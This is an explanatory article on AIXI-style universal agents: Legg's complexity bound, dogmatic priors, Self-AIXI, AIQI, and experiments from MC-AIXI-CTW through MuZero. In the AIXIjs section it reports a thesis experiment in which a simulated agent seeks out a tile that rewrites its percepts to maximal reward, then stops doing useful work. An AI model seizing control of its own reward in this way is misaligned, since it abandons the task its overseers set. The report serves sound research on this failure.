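$$K(p) \;\geq\; K(\omega) - c \;>\; n - c$$

A predictor that can learn every sequence generated by a program of up to 1,000 bits must itself contain about 1,000 bits. Guessing at random doesn't help, because a program that runs the predictor $p$ can estimate which bit $p$ is less likely to guess and print that one, so $p$ does no better than chance. The result also holds for measures of complexity that count running time or memory, since flipping a bit takes almost no extra time or memory. Solomonoff induction is exempt from the theorem only because it is incomputable,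 so no program can run it and print the opposite of its predictions.

The bound is nearly exact. Legg describes a predictor of about $n + 2\log_2 n$ bits that learns every sequence up to complexity $n$. It stores $h$, the number of programs of up to $n$ bits that print forever. To make a prediction, it runs all programs of up to $n$ bits side by side until $h$ of them have printed enough symbols, then copies one whose output matches the data. Without $h$, it could not determine when to stop waiting for slow programs, the same difficulty that makes Solomonoff induction incomputable. No general procedure can calculate $h$, so the proof that this predictor exists does not show how to build it for large $n$.

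### How much the theorem rules out

Legg's theorem is a worst-case result. The sequence that defeats $p$ comes from a program that runs $p$ at every step. An opponent with a copy of an agent's code could do this, but a natural process like the weather does not.

The sequences that require a complex predictor are also very unusual, because they are all practically impossible to compute. Legg proved that one short, fixed program can learn every sequence whose $n$-th bit, from some point onwards, takes fewer than $2^n$ steps to compute. After seeing $n$ bits, this program runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps each, and copies the first, in a fixed order, whose output fits the data. The same method works with a limit of $2^{2^n}$ steps, or any other computable limit.

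A short program can therefore be a very general learner if it has enough compute. This one needs about $2^{2n+2}$ steps per prediction. A computer that performs $10^{18}$ steps a second would take about five seconds to predict the 31st bit and about $6 \times 10^{42}$ seconds to predict the 101st.

The theorem also applies only to the learner's complexity before it has seen any data. A simple program can detect that a sequence repeats, store the repeating block and predict the sequence perfectly from then on, even if the block is a billion random bits that no short program could print. Likewise, a short training program could acquire an enormous amount of knowledge without contradicting Legg's theorem.

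In Legg's construction, nearly all the extra information is about which programs run forever, so the theorem doesn't show that a strong predictor needs built-in knowledge of physics or language. High complexity alone also doesn't indicate ability. Pasting a megabyte of random bits into a program raises its complexity by about eight million bits without improving its predictions.

Legg extends the result to reinforcement learning, since an agent has to predict the rewards of its actions. Hutter's bounded agent AIXItl, for example, has short code, so it must fail in some fairly simple environments. One such environment rewards correct predictions of a sequence built to contradict AIXItl's predictions. Generating that sequence requires running AIXItl itself, which takes far longer than the $t$ steps per cycle that AIXItl allows each of its candidate programs.

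Legg also argues that, for large $n$, a given consistent set of axioms cannot prove that any specific predictor learns every sequence up to complexity $n$, even though such predictors exist. If there were such a proof, a short program could find it by searching all possible proofs. That program would then be a short description of the predictor, because apart from a fixed amount of code it needs only the few bits that specify $n$. But the predictor must have a complexity of about $n$, which is a contradiction when $n$ is large. The argument is related to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any such set of axioms leaves some true statements unprovable. Legg estimates that the barrier lies at around 1,000 bits, and concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour".

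The barrier applies to one extremely strong guarantee, and mathematicians can still prove weaker ones. Legg proved one for the short program that learns all quickly computable sequences, and Filan and colleagues proved one for their speed prior. The conclusion above is therefore too broad if it means that theory has little to offer.

### The prior knowledge missing from AIXI's formula

AIXI is incomputable, so Legg's theorem does not apply to it. But its competence still depends on information that the formula does not contain. The clearest case is Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior", which strongly favours a trap environment that forever punishes any departure from a chosen policy.

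The dogmatic policy can be worse than guessing. Suppose AIXI earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets only every third bit right. AIXI sticks to it and averages 1/3, while a coin flipper averages 1/2. Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior for an agent that lives for $m$ cycles, using a universal machine whose programs all begin with $m$ bits that scramble the agent's actions. Averaged over the scramblings, every sequence of actions has the same expected result, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

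These problems also arise for mixtures over smaller classes of environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adapts the dogmatic prior to classes that do not contain the agent's own mixture. It pairs every environment in the class with a twin that behaves identically until the agent departs from the policy, and gives the twin much more weight than the original. Leike and Hutter say that Bayesian reinforcement learners in general are vulnerable to this. One exception is a class of environments in which the agent can always recover from its mistakes, provided that its effective horizon grows without limit.

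An obvious reply is that nobody would choose such a strange machine. In *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, participants suggest that an ordinary programming language such as C++ should avoid the problem. There is good reason to expect this, because the program for a trap in an ordinary language has to include the normal environment, a description of the policy, and a check that the agent is following it. If the description and the check add 100 bits, the trap starts with $2^{-100}$ times the weight of the normal environment, far too little to deter the agent.

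But no one has proved that every harmful trap takes so many bits to describe in C++, and the participants admit that they are relying on instinct. Some policies, such as doing nothing, take very few bits. It is also hard to define an ordinary machine formally. One could require that it run programs written for some reference machine with little overhead, but a dogmatic machine passes that test. With the construction's parameter at 0.01, it needs only 7 extra bits to run any program written for the reference machine. Requiring short translations in both directions limits how complicated the dogma can be, but someone still has to choose the reference machine. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to find a natural machine by considering how easily machines simulate one another, which failed because the average he was looking for does not exist.

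Another remedy is to make the agent explore. One participant in the LessWrong discussion proposes a training phase in which operators override the agent's actions, so that it learns it won't be punished for departing from the policy. A second participant objects that a bad prior might favour a world just like ours except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the Sun. No safe training phase could correct that belief. Researchers have designed agents that explore enough to overcome any universal prior, but Leike and Hutter point out that such an agent must take actions it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. To explore a sensible amount, an agent needs to know which experiments are dangerous, and its builders have to supply that knowledge through the prior or training.

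### Self-AIXI

AIXI combines a predictor with an exhaustive plan of its own future actions. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, asked whether the planning is necessary. Their agent, Self-AIXI, keeps AIXI's mixture over environments, $\xi$, and adds a mixture over policies, $\zeta$, with which it predicts its own actions. After a history $h$ it chooses

$$\pi_S(h) := \arg\max_a Q_\xi^\zeta(h, a)$$

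where $Q_\xi^\zeta(h,a)$ is the expected future reward from taking action $a$ now and then behaving as $\zeta$ predicts. AIXI assumes that all its later actions will be the best possible ones, so it has to search for them. Self-AIXI compares only the actions available now.

Self-AIXI improves because its choices become data for its policy mixture. In the playground slide example, resting earns a reward of 1 per cycle and a ride earns 16. Over two cycles, resting is worth 2. If Self-AIXI assigns a 50 percent chance to sliding once it reaches the top, climbing is worth 8, so it climbs. At the top it slides, because sliding earns 16 and not sliding earns nothing. The policy mixture then gives more weight to policies that slide, so the estimated value of climbing rises towards 16, and Self-AIXI learns the plan that AIXI would have found by search.

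Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's, but the proof relies on an assumption that rules out certain bad self-predictions. For example, if Self-AIXI gave itself only a 5 percent chance of sliding, it would value climbing at 0.8, so it would rest at the bottom forever and never find out what it does at the top. The assumption is roughly that the actions the agent rejects would not leave it much further short of the best possible performance than the actions it takes. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, remark that nobody has shown this to hold for any combination of policies and environments.

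*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) repaired the proof by having Self-AIXI occasionally act at random. In the slide example, a random action eventually takes the agent to the top, where it slides and corrects its prediction. But the agent comes only within a fixed margin of the best performance, because some of its random actions are bad.

### The grain-of-truth condition

Both proofs require Self-AIXI's own policy to be in its mixture. This is a case of the grain-of-truth condition, which the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced in 1993. Under this condition, a Bayesian learner's prior must give some weight to the truth. The condition is hard to satisfy for an agent that predicts itself, because its actions depend on its predictions. For example, if the mixture contains exactly the computable policies, the agent's own policy is incomputable and therefore not in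 the mixture.

Wyeth and colleagues solve the problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. A program could query the oracle about whether it will print 1 with a probability above one half, then do the opposite of the answer. A definite yes or no would be wrong. But a reflective oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly at the threshold. If it answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 half the time, which is consistent with the random answer. Legg's proof depends on the same kind of contrary program.

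Using a reflective oracle, Wyeth and colleagues construct a class of policies that contains every computable policy and a version of Self-AIXI. No computer can provide the oracle's answers on demand, although some reflective oracles are limit computable. In this construction, Self-AIXI still models itself separately from the world. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that the agent does not consider itself part of its environment.

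### AIQI

Self-AIXI predicts its future actions instead of searching for them, but it still uses a world model to predict their consequences. Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), has no explicit world model and never simulates the future. It predicts only its return, the total reward over the next $H$ cycles, with later rewards counting for less. In each cycle, it does the following:

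1. For every available action, it predicts how likely each possible return is, using a weighted mixture of return-predictors.
2. It takes the action with the highest expected return, except that with a small probability $\tau$ it picks an action at random.
3. It records the reward and updates the weights of the return-predictors as the returns of earlier actions become known.

The delay in step 3 complicates the design. If $H$ is 10, the return of an action taken in cycle 50 is unknown until the reward of cycle 59 arrives. AIQI therefore uses $N$ mixtures in turn, where $N$ is at least $H$. Each mixture uses a copy of the history that includes the return of only every $N$-th action, and those returns are all known by the time the mixture's turn comes.

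Kim and Lee prove that, for any margin ε above zero, AIQI can be set up so that its expected return eventually stays within ε of the best achievable, with probability 1. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, each cycle's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, and the margin is 0.1. Their formulas then allow one random action in 1,000 cycles, returns rounded to 1,000 levels, a horizon of 66 cycles and 104 mixtures. AIXI does not meet this standard. Kim and Lee cite a 2011 proof by Tor Lattimore and Hutter that no agent without randomness can meet it for every margin below 1/4.

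The guarantee requires a grain of truth, meaning that the mixtures must include a return-predictor that gives the true probabilities of AIQI's own returns in the actual environment. Those returns depend on AIQI's actions, which depend on its mixtures. Kim and Lee use a reflective oracle to satisfy this condition for a very broad class of environments, so the version with the broadest guarantee is incomputable. They also ran experiments with a computable approximation.

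The theorem does not limit how long AIQI may take to reach the margin, and it compares AIQI only with the best any agent could do from AIQI's current situation. If a random action makes further reward impossible, the best achievable return falls to zero, so AIQI meets the standard while earning nothing. Catt and colleagues cite a proof that agents satisfying closely related standards are certain to die. An agent that keeps acting at random will eventually try fatal actions if they remain available, although a dogmatic AIXI has the opposite problem of exploring too little.

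AIQI's lack of a world model also has two disadvantages. First, if AIQI learns from the record of another agent that behaved badly, it learns what each action was worth when followed by more bad behaviour, and could therefore choose the wrong action. Kim and Lee prove that this can happen even when AIXI would learn to act optimally from the same record. Second, AIQI's predictions are tied to one reward signal. If its designers changed the reward, it would have to learn new returns, whereas an agent with a world model could use that model to plan for the new goal.

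### Whether planning is a separate ingredient

Self-AIXI and AIQI show that a general agent does not need a theory of planning as elaborate as expectimax. An agent that predicts its own returns well enough can perform almost optimally by taking the action with the highest predicted return. Any programmer could write that rule, but using it requires the predictor, and someone who already had the predictor would gain little from knowing the AIXI formula.

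AIQI still needs knowledge of the world, because to predict its return accurately for every action it must learn whatever features of the environment affect its rewards. A chess player who could always tell how likely each move was to win would not need to calculate variations, but that judgement would have to reflect a great deal about chess. AIQI combines the world model and the learned heuristics in one predictor.

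These proofs concern agents with unlimited experience and, in their most general form, incomputable predictors. They do not show that learning to predict returns takes less computation than searching. Catt and colleagues describe Self-AIXI as transferring computation from planning to prediction, which leaves open how much it saves. On real hardware, searching at decision time may take less computation than training a predictor good enough to make the search unnecessary.

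## Experiments with programs built from the AIXI formula

MC-AIXI-CTW, which Joel Veness and four co-authors including Hutter developed between 2009 and 2011, was the first practical program built directly from the AIXI formula. It approximates both parts of the formula with methods that need less compute. Context tree weighting (the CTW in the name) replaces the mixture over all programs, and Monte Carlo tree search (the MC) replaces full expectimax. The program runs on an ordinary workstation, so its results show what the formula can contribute when compute is limited.

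### Context tree weighting

Context tree weighting predicts a sequence one bit at a time, using only the latest $D$ bits. Like Solomonoff induction, it mixes many models and gives simpler ones more weight, but its models are small decision trees called prediction suffix trees. To use one, the program starts at the root and takes one branch if the latest bit was 1 and the other if it was 0. It repeats this with each earlier bit in turn until it reaches a leaf, which holds the probability that the next bit will be a 1. In an example from Veness and colleagues, the string 1110 ends in a 0 preceded by a 1, which leads to a leaf with a probability of 0.3.

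Each leaf learns by counting the bits that have followed its context. If a 1 has followed $b$ times and a 0 has followed $a$ times, the leaf predicts a 1 next with probability $(b + \tfrac{1}{2})/(a + b + 1)$. This is one half before any data arrive, and 0.625 after two 1s and a 0.

There are far too many trees to run one by one. Only 5 have a depth of at most 2, but 677 have a depth of at most 4, and about 210 billion have a depth of at most 6. At a depth of 96, which Veness and colleagues used for several problems, the number of trees has more than $10^{28}$ digits. Context tree weighting nevertheless computes the exact mixture over all of them, because the trees share most of their parts. It stores a single full tree and gives each node $n$ a weighted probability for the bits seen in that context:

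$$P_w^n = \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_{kt}^n + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_w^{n0}\,P_w^{n1}$$

Here $P_{kt}^n$ is the probability the counting rule assigns to those bits if the tree stops at $n$, and $P_w^{n0}$ and $P_w^{n1}$ are the weighted probabilities of the two branches below. Half the weight goes to ignoring all older bits, and half to splitting on the next older one. At the bottom level, $P_w^n$ is $P_{kt}^n$. A new bit changes only the nodes on one path from root to leaf, so the work per bit is proportional to $D$.

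If $D = 1$ and the bits 1, 0, 1, 0 arrive after an initial 0, a tree that ignores the past gives these four bits a probability of 3/128. A tree that splits on the latest bit gives them 18/128, because each bit has differed from the one before it. The two trees started with equal weights, so the second now has 6/7 of the total. It gives a probability of 5/6 that the next bit is 1, the first gives 1/2, and the mixture gives about 79 percent.

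To turn this into a world model, MC-AIXI-CTW writes every action, observation and reward as bits and keeps a separate context tree for each bit of the percept. It uses actions as context but does not predict them. If the environment's rules stay fixed and depend only on a limited number of recent cycles, and $D$ is large enough, the average squared error per cycle over $n$ cycles shrinks roughly in proportion to $(\log n)/n$. The time per prediction does not grow with the length of the history, so the program can run for millions of cycles.

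The drawback is a much narrower class of models. AIXI's mixture contains every program, including ones that count, do arithmetic or store a map, whereas a prediction suffix tree can use only the last $D$ bits of history. In Pac-Man, $D$ was 96 and each cycle took 26 bits, so a prediction could depend on less than four cycles of play. However long it plays, the program cannot keep a record of which parts of the maze it has already cleared.

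A tree must also branch on every newer bit before it can use an older one. If only the tenth-latest bit matters, the tree needs 512 separate copies of the same rule, and each copy has to learn from its own data. This is impractical for percepts with thousands of bits. Veness and colleagues say it would be unrealistic to expect their program to cope with real-world images or sound.

### Monte Carlo tree search

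Full expectimax examines every possible future, while Monte Carlo tree search samples futures from the world model and concentrates on the promising ones. The version in MC-AIXI-CTW, called ρUCT, repeats four steps until its time runs out.

1. Starting from the present, follow futures that earlier simulations have explored. At each decision, take the action with the highest score (defined below). After each action, draw a percept at random from the world model's predictions.
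2. On reaching a point that no simulation has visited, add it to the search tree.
3. From there to the horizon, choose actions at random and keep drawing percepts from the world model.
4. Add up the simulated reward and update the average reward of every point along the path.

After a simulated history $h$, the score of action $a$ is

$$\frac{\hat{V}(ha)}{m(\beta - \alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

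where $\hat{V}(ha)$ is the average simulated reward after taking $a$, $m$ is the number of cycles left before the horizon, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the smallest and largest rewards possible in one cycle. $T$ counts visits, and the constant $C$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term favours actions that have done well so far, and the second favours actions that the search has seldom tried. The real agent finally takes the action with the highest average.

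As the number of simulations grows, these averages converge to the values that full expectimax would give for the same world model. With a few hundred simulations, they are only estimates. If a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any one simulation, there is about a 61 percent chance that it won't occur in any of 500 simulations.

Unlike AIXI, the program also needs a separate rule for exploration, because its horizon is short. A planner that looks four cycles ahead ignores any benefit that arrives later. Veness and colleagues therefore made their program act at random some of the time, with a probability that gradually fell. In noughts and crosses, nearly every action was random at first, and about 61 percent still were after 500,000 cycles.

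### Results on small problems

Veness and colleagues tested the program on nine problems, using a workstation with two four-core processors and 24 gigabytes of memory. The program started without the rules of any problem, although they chose the context length, horizon and exploration rate separately for each one. They let the program learn while exploring, then switched exploration off and measured its average reward over 5,000 cycles. The best possible score is known for eight of the problems, and the program came close to it with the following resources.

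| Problem | Task | Cycles of experience | Simulations per decision | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with four cells | find the rewarded cell when all cells look alike | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 |
| Cheese maze | find the cheese, seeing only adjacent walls | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 |
| Tiger | listen at two doors, then open the one without the tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 |
| Extended Tiger | listen while seated, then stand up and open a door | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 |
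| 4 × 4 grid | reach one corner without seeing anything | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 |
| Noughts and crosses | beat an opponent who moves at random | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | exploit an opponent who repeats rock after winning with it | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | play second against an opponent with an optimal strategy | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 |

Veness and colleagues note that computing the best policy for these problems is not difficult given a full model of the environment, so most of the challenge was in learning the model.

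The program learned noughts and crosses slowly. A player makes at most five moves in a game, so 500,000 cycles is at least 100,000 games. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010), an earlier conference paper, reports that the main difficulty was learning not to lose at once by choosing an occupied square. A child learns this rule from one sentence, but the program has no concept of a square, only bits in a certain order, so it had to discover the rule separately in many contexts.

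Kuhn poker took ten times as much experience, although the deck has only a king, a queen and a jack, and the player can only pass or bet. The second player can average at most 1/18 of a chip per round against an optimal opponent, and the program reached about that level. The conference paper describes this as the most impressive result, because the program learned to play well without knowing the rules or the opponent's strategy.

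MC-AIXI-CTW did at least as well as two other learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on these smaller problems. U-Tree, from 1996, groups histories into a small number of states and splits a state when the data show that it mixes situations with different expected rewards. Active-LZ predicts using a data-compression method. In the conference paper's tests on biased rock-paper-scissors, MC-AIXI-CTW played optimally within a million cycles. Active-LZ was still not playing optimally after 100 million, according to its developers' published results.

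The comparison has some gaps. U-Tree had no public reference code, so Veness and colleagues wrote and tuned their own version, but it was so slow that they limited it to 50,000 cycles per problem. Active-LZ was too slow to run on noughts and crosses because it has to list every possible percept in each cycle. Both rivals lost partly because they needed so much computation. On small problems, though, MC-AIXI-CTW usually needed more computation per decision than either of them, because it searches before each action while they act on stored estimates.

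A modest change to the world model also seems to have greatly reduced the number of cycles needed. The conference version used one context tree for all the bits of a percept, so it could treat an observation bit as a reward bit. It needed a million cycles for biased rock-paper-scissors and 50,000 for the cheese maze. The later version used a separate tree for each bit and needed 10,000 cycles for rock-paper-scissors and 2,500 for the maze. The two versions also used different numbers of simulations for rock-paper-scissors, so the trees may not account for the whole improvement in that game.

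### Pac-Man with limited sight

The ninth problem, a version of Pac-Man, was much larger, with about $10^{60}$ possible states. Veness and colleagues don't know the best possible score. The player can tell whether there are walls next to it, whether a ghost or food is in a direct line of sight, and whether food is close enough to smell. It loses 1 point for each move, 10 for hitting a wall and 50 if a ghost catches it. It gains 10 for each food pellet and 100 for clearing the maze.

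The program learned to avoid walls, find food from limited information, and run from ghosts. Its score rose with experience and with the number of simulations per decision. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, which Veness and colleagues call the main subtlety it missed. But their list of rewards includes none for eating a ghost, so chasing them may have brought little benefit. The program also behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in sight. Its limited memory and horizon may explain this, since in such a corridor there may be no useful information in the last four moves and no reward within the next four.

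The result shows that the program can learn useful behaviour in a large environment. It does not show how the program compares with other methods, because no scores from them are available for this game.

### When tree search matters

Veness and colleagues also measured how much the tree search, ρUCT, contributed. They kept the learned world model and the number of simulations, but replaced ρUCT with one-step rollouts. This simpler method tries each available action, follows it with random actions up to the horizon, and picks the action with the best average result, so it never looks for a good second move.

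In six of the eight smaller problems, the average reward fell by at most 0.03, if at all. In biased rock-paper-scissors it fell from 0.25 to 0.20. The largest drop was in Extended Tiger, from 3.97 to −0.97.

The rules of the two Tiger problems may explain why. In the original version, opening the tiger's door loses 100 points, opening the other door earns 10, and listening loses 1. Listening gives the right answer 85 percent of the time. After two matching answers, the agent can be about 97 percent sure where the tiger is, so opening the indicated door earns about 6.7 points on average. A one-step planner can calculate this gain because opening the door is its next action.

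In Extended Tiger the gold is worth 30 points, but the agent must stand up before it can open a door, and listening is useful only while it is seated. Suppose the agent has listened enough to locate the tiger. A one-step planner simulates standing up and then acting at random. Opening a random door gains 30 points half the time and loses 100 the other half, an average of −35. The planner therefore rates standing up as a mistake, however much information the agent has. An average reward of −0.97 is close to what the agent would get by sitting and listening forever. Tree search avoids the problem because its later simulations choose the safe door more often.

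On most of the test problems, a crude planner with a good world model did almost as well as a much better planner with the same model. Veness and colleagues attribute this to their modest test problems, in which an accurate model mattered more than multi-step planning. Their explanation fits the numbers, but the result does not show that planning is unimportant in general. Many real tasks resemble Extended Tiger in that the first steps are worthwhile only if sensible ones follow.

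In a preliminary experiment, Veness and colleagues added a learned heuristic to the program. It predicted which actions the program's own search would choose and used those, rather than random actions, to continue each simulation. This significantly improved performance in the cheese maze, and results were similar on the other problems they tried. Self-AIXI is a later theory built around the same idea of an agent that predicts its own choices.

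In 2026, Kim and Lee tested AIQI-CTW, a computable version of AIQI, against MC-AIXI-CTW. Their choice of a program that was then about sixteen years old for comparison suggests that this line of research has moved slowly.

### AIXIjs

The next substantial set of experiments came from AIXIjs, a program that runs AIXI-like agents in a web browser. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) used it in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* to compare several agents in a maze on a 10 × 10 grid. One tile contains a dispenser, and in each cycle the agent spends there, it has a 75 percent chance of receiving 100 points. The agent loses 1 point for walking over an empty tile and 10 for hitting a wall. It can observe only the walls next to it. The best policy is to find the dispenser and stay there.

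AIXIjs uses the tree search from MC-AIXI-CTW, with 600 simulations per decision and a horizon of six cycles, but its world models have much more knowledge built in. A mixture over all possible mazes would be far too large, since even a 6 × 6 grid with two kinds of tile has $2^{36}$ arrangements, or about 70 billion. Aslanides and colleagues therefore wrote two special models. The first includes the full layout and has to learn only which tile holds the dispenser, which leaves 100 possibilities. The second, the Dirichlet model, has to learn what is on each tile, but it starts with the grid structure, the kinds of tile and the rules of movement.

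With the first model, the agent stopped exploring as soon as it found the dispenser, because no uncertainty remained. With the Dirichlet model, it explored more of the maze and sometimes left the dispenser to look for a better one. Aslanides and colleagues report that the agent performed significantly better with the Dirichlet model, but in *AIXIJS* (2016), the thesis on which the paper is based, Aslanides reports a lower average reward with that model and attributes this to the extra exploration.

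The experiments also show that a long-run guarantee may be a poor guide to performance with limited resources. Thompson sampling picks one possible environment at random, weighted by its probability, and acts for a while as if it were the true one. Unlike AIXI's, its average performance has been proven to eventually approach the best possible. In the maze, it usually did worse than the AIXI-like agent. If the environment it picked had the dispenser more than six steps away, the planner could not look that far ahead, so the agent did nothing useful until it picked again.

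Planning took a lot of computation even on this scale. ρUCT treats the world model as a black box, so it does not detect that walking left and then right leads back to the same tile, and it wastes many simulations on such loops. In the thesis, an agent given an exact model of the maze still failed to find the dispenser when it had very few simulations per decision.

One test in the thesis examined the worry that an AIXI-like agent would seize control of its reward. Aslanides added a tile that alters the agent so that all its later percepts are maximally rewarding. The agent looked for the dispenser as usual until this tile came within its six-step horizon, then went straight to the tile. After that it did nothing useful, since every action seemed equally good. This is the behaviour that the informal arguments predict. It depends on the world model, because the planner can favour the tile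 only if the model predicts what the tile will do.

### Adding human knowledge

Later programs widened the range of environments that context trees can handle. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) introduced Φ-AIXI-CTW, whose trees branch on the answers to yes-or-no questions about the history instead of on recent bits. A question can cover any length of history and use any concept its author can express in formal logic. People write a large set of questions, and the program selects the ones that help predict rewards.

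One of the simpler tests was a betting game called Jackpot, in which a bet usually wins if the current cycle number is a multiple of a number on a hidden list. The agent could choose from 1,000 questions. Some were about whether the cycle number was a multiple of a particular number, and others were useless, such as whether a random bit was 1. The agent had to find the relevant questions, but its designers had already built the divisibility tests into them.

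The main test was a simulated epidemic in a network of 1,133 people and 5,451 connections, based on e-mail data. At each step the agent could do nothing, vaccinate a fifth of the population, or quarantine a chosen share of the best-placed people in the network. It lost reward for these measures and for every positive test, and gained a bonus for ending the epidemic. It started with 1,489 questions about things such as the infection rate in different groups, whether that rate was changing, and which measures the agent had used recently. It kept between 23 and 34 of them.

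Φ-AIXI-CTW learned plausible policies. When vaccines were weak and infections were heavily penalized, it imposed quarantines almost continuously and ended the epidemic quickly. When vaccines were strong, it mostly vaccinated. U-Tree and PARSS, another tree-based method, had the same 1,489 questions, but neither improved with experience.

The choice of questions was decisive. When Yang-Zhao and colleagues replaced their selection method with Random Forest, a standard technique, the agent's performance got worse during training. The agent had the same planner and about as many questions as before, 30 in each run. The researchers think it probably failed because none of the 30 questions concerned the change in the infection rate.

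With strong vaccines, even the successful version kept vaccinating people who already had the maximum immunity, which wasted money. The questions did not give it enough information to work out that a third dose was useless. Yang-Zhao and colleagues expect that better domain knowledge in the original set of questions would solve this.

If a fixed set of questions leaves something important out of all an agent's models, more data cannot fix that. AIXI does not have this problem. *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023) describes DynamicHedgeAIXI, an agent to which a human operator can add new models while it is running. The agent weights each model by how well it has predicted rewards. A new model has no record, so it starts with the weight it would have if it had predicted as well as the agent's whole mixture up to then. A good new model can therefore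 gain influence quickly. The operator can also remove old models when memory runs short.

In tests that again included epidemic control, the agent adapted quickly to new models that improved its performance, which is useful when people and machines work as a team. The result also suggests that, after more than a decade of work, the most practical way to give agents built from the AIXI formula a better world model was for someone to supply it.

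### Whether these programs perform poorly

MC-AIXI-CTW learned eight different small tasks to a near-optimal standard with one general method, and matched or beat the rival agents it was tested against. That was a good result for its time, and it showed that AIXI could lead to a working program, which had been an open question. Veness and colleagues wrote in 2010 that their agent would "perform poorly" in any environment that a context tree of limited depth cannot predict well, but the results on small problems make that phrase an unfair description of this whole line of research.

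On large problems the criticism is fair. The epidemic simulation is the most complex problem these programs have handled well, and there they were compared only with U-Tree and a method from 2017, both based on decision trees. As Aslanides and colleagues acknowledge, neural networks had reached superhuman scores in many Atari video games by 2015 and had mastered the board game Go by 2016. No program built directly from AIXI has shown comparable results. In 2022 Yang-Zhao and colleagues still considered it an open problem whether anyone could build a good practical approximation of AIXI.

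More compute would remove only some of the obstacles. It allows more simulations, which helped in Pac-Man, and the compute needed for a longer context or horizon grows only in proportion to its length. But extra simulations use the same world model, so they cannot correct its errors. A longer context also requires more experience, because the model's trees have more distinctions to learn. The larger advances after 2010 came mainly from changes to the world model, and people supplied much of the content: the structure of a maze, questions about infection rates, or complete new models. AIXIjs and Φ-AIXI-CTW both kept the 2010 tree search with few changes.

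The source code for MC-AIXI-CTW and AIXIjs has been public for years, so anyone can download a general planner derived from the AIXI formula. To use it on anything much larger than a maze, they would first need a world model that can represent the task and enough experience to train that model.

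## Experiments that separate search, world models and learned heuristics

Researchers can test how much a system depends on one part by removing it and measuring how far performance drops, a method called ablation. Removing tree search from MC-AIXI-CTW, a program built directly from the AIXI formula, made a large difference only in Extended Tiger. Such programs were tested on small tasks, so they provide little evidence about what a strong planner needs. Game-playing systems with neural networks offer a better test, and researchers have run ablations on many of them. In these stronger systems, the drop depends on the game and on whether search is removed only during play or during training as well.

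### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

AlphaGo Zero (DeepMind, 2017) learned Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves. For each position, its neural network outputs two learned heuristics, a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Monte Carlo tree search uses the probabilities to decide which moves to examine and the estimates to judge the positions it reaches. The rules of Go serve as a perfect world model.

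*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a training loop. In every position of a practice game, the program runs a tree search, which usually finds a stronger move than the network would choose alone. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimate of who will win comes closer to the actual result. The improved network makes the next searches stronger. The final version played 29 million games against itself in about 40 days.

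Silver and colleagues then held a tournament with five seconds of thinking time per move. They also entered the network without search, so it played its most probable move. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means a 75 percent chance of winning, the network alone reached 3,055 and the full program 5,185. By the standard Elo formula, that 2,130-point gap means odds of about 200,000 to 1 in the full program's favor.

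Even without search, the network rated just below AlphaGo Fan (3,144), which used tree search and 176 graphics processors to beat the European champion in 2015. Two years of improvements in training had made the learned heuristics alone almost as strong as the older program's heuristics and search combined.

In another experiment from the same paper, Silver and colleagues trained four different networks on the same games and gave each one the same tree search. A newer network design improved the program by over 600 Elo points. Combining the separate networks for choosing moves and evaluating positions into one added about 600 more, partly because a single network takes less computation. Search made a fixed network much stronger, but how much it helped also depended heavily on which network guided it.

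The tournament understates the importance of search, because the network that played without search was trained entirely to imitate a search. It also doesn't test the world model, since every search used the exact rules of Go.

### MuZero's learned world model

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a program that plans without being given the rules of the game. One part of its neural network converts a board or a video-game screen into a set of numbers called a hidden state. A second part predicts how an action would change those numbers and what reward it would bring, and a third predicts the promising moves and the value of the position. The hidden state is trained only to make these predictions accurate, so it can leave out any detail of the board or screen that doesn't affect planning.

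In Go, MuZero slightly outperformed AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that plans with the real rules. MuZero trained with about 0.1 seconds of search per move, but its learned model still matched a perfect model when searches ran for up to 10 seconds. Replacing the exact rules with a learned model did not measurably weaken play, although MuZero needed a great deal of training to learn the model.

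Search mattered much less in the 57 Atari video games that Schrittwieser and colleagues tested. Scores rose slightly with more simulations and levelled off at around 100 simulations. The program played well even when it chose moves using the network alone. The researchers suggest that the learned model was less accurate in these games, and that the network had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training.

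To test the training method, they also trained a similar network on Ms. Pac-Man with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience and uses no search. It learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. They changed the learning method and removed search at the same time, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed to the worse results.

### Search during training and search during play

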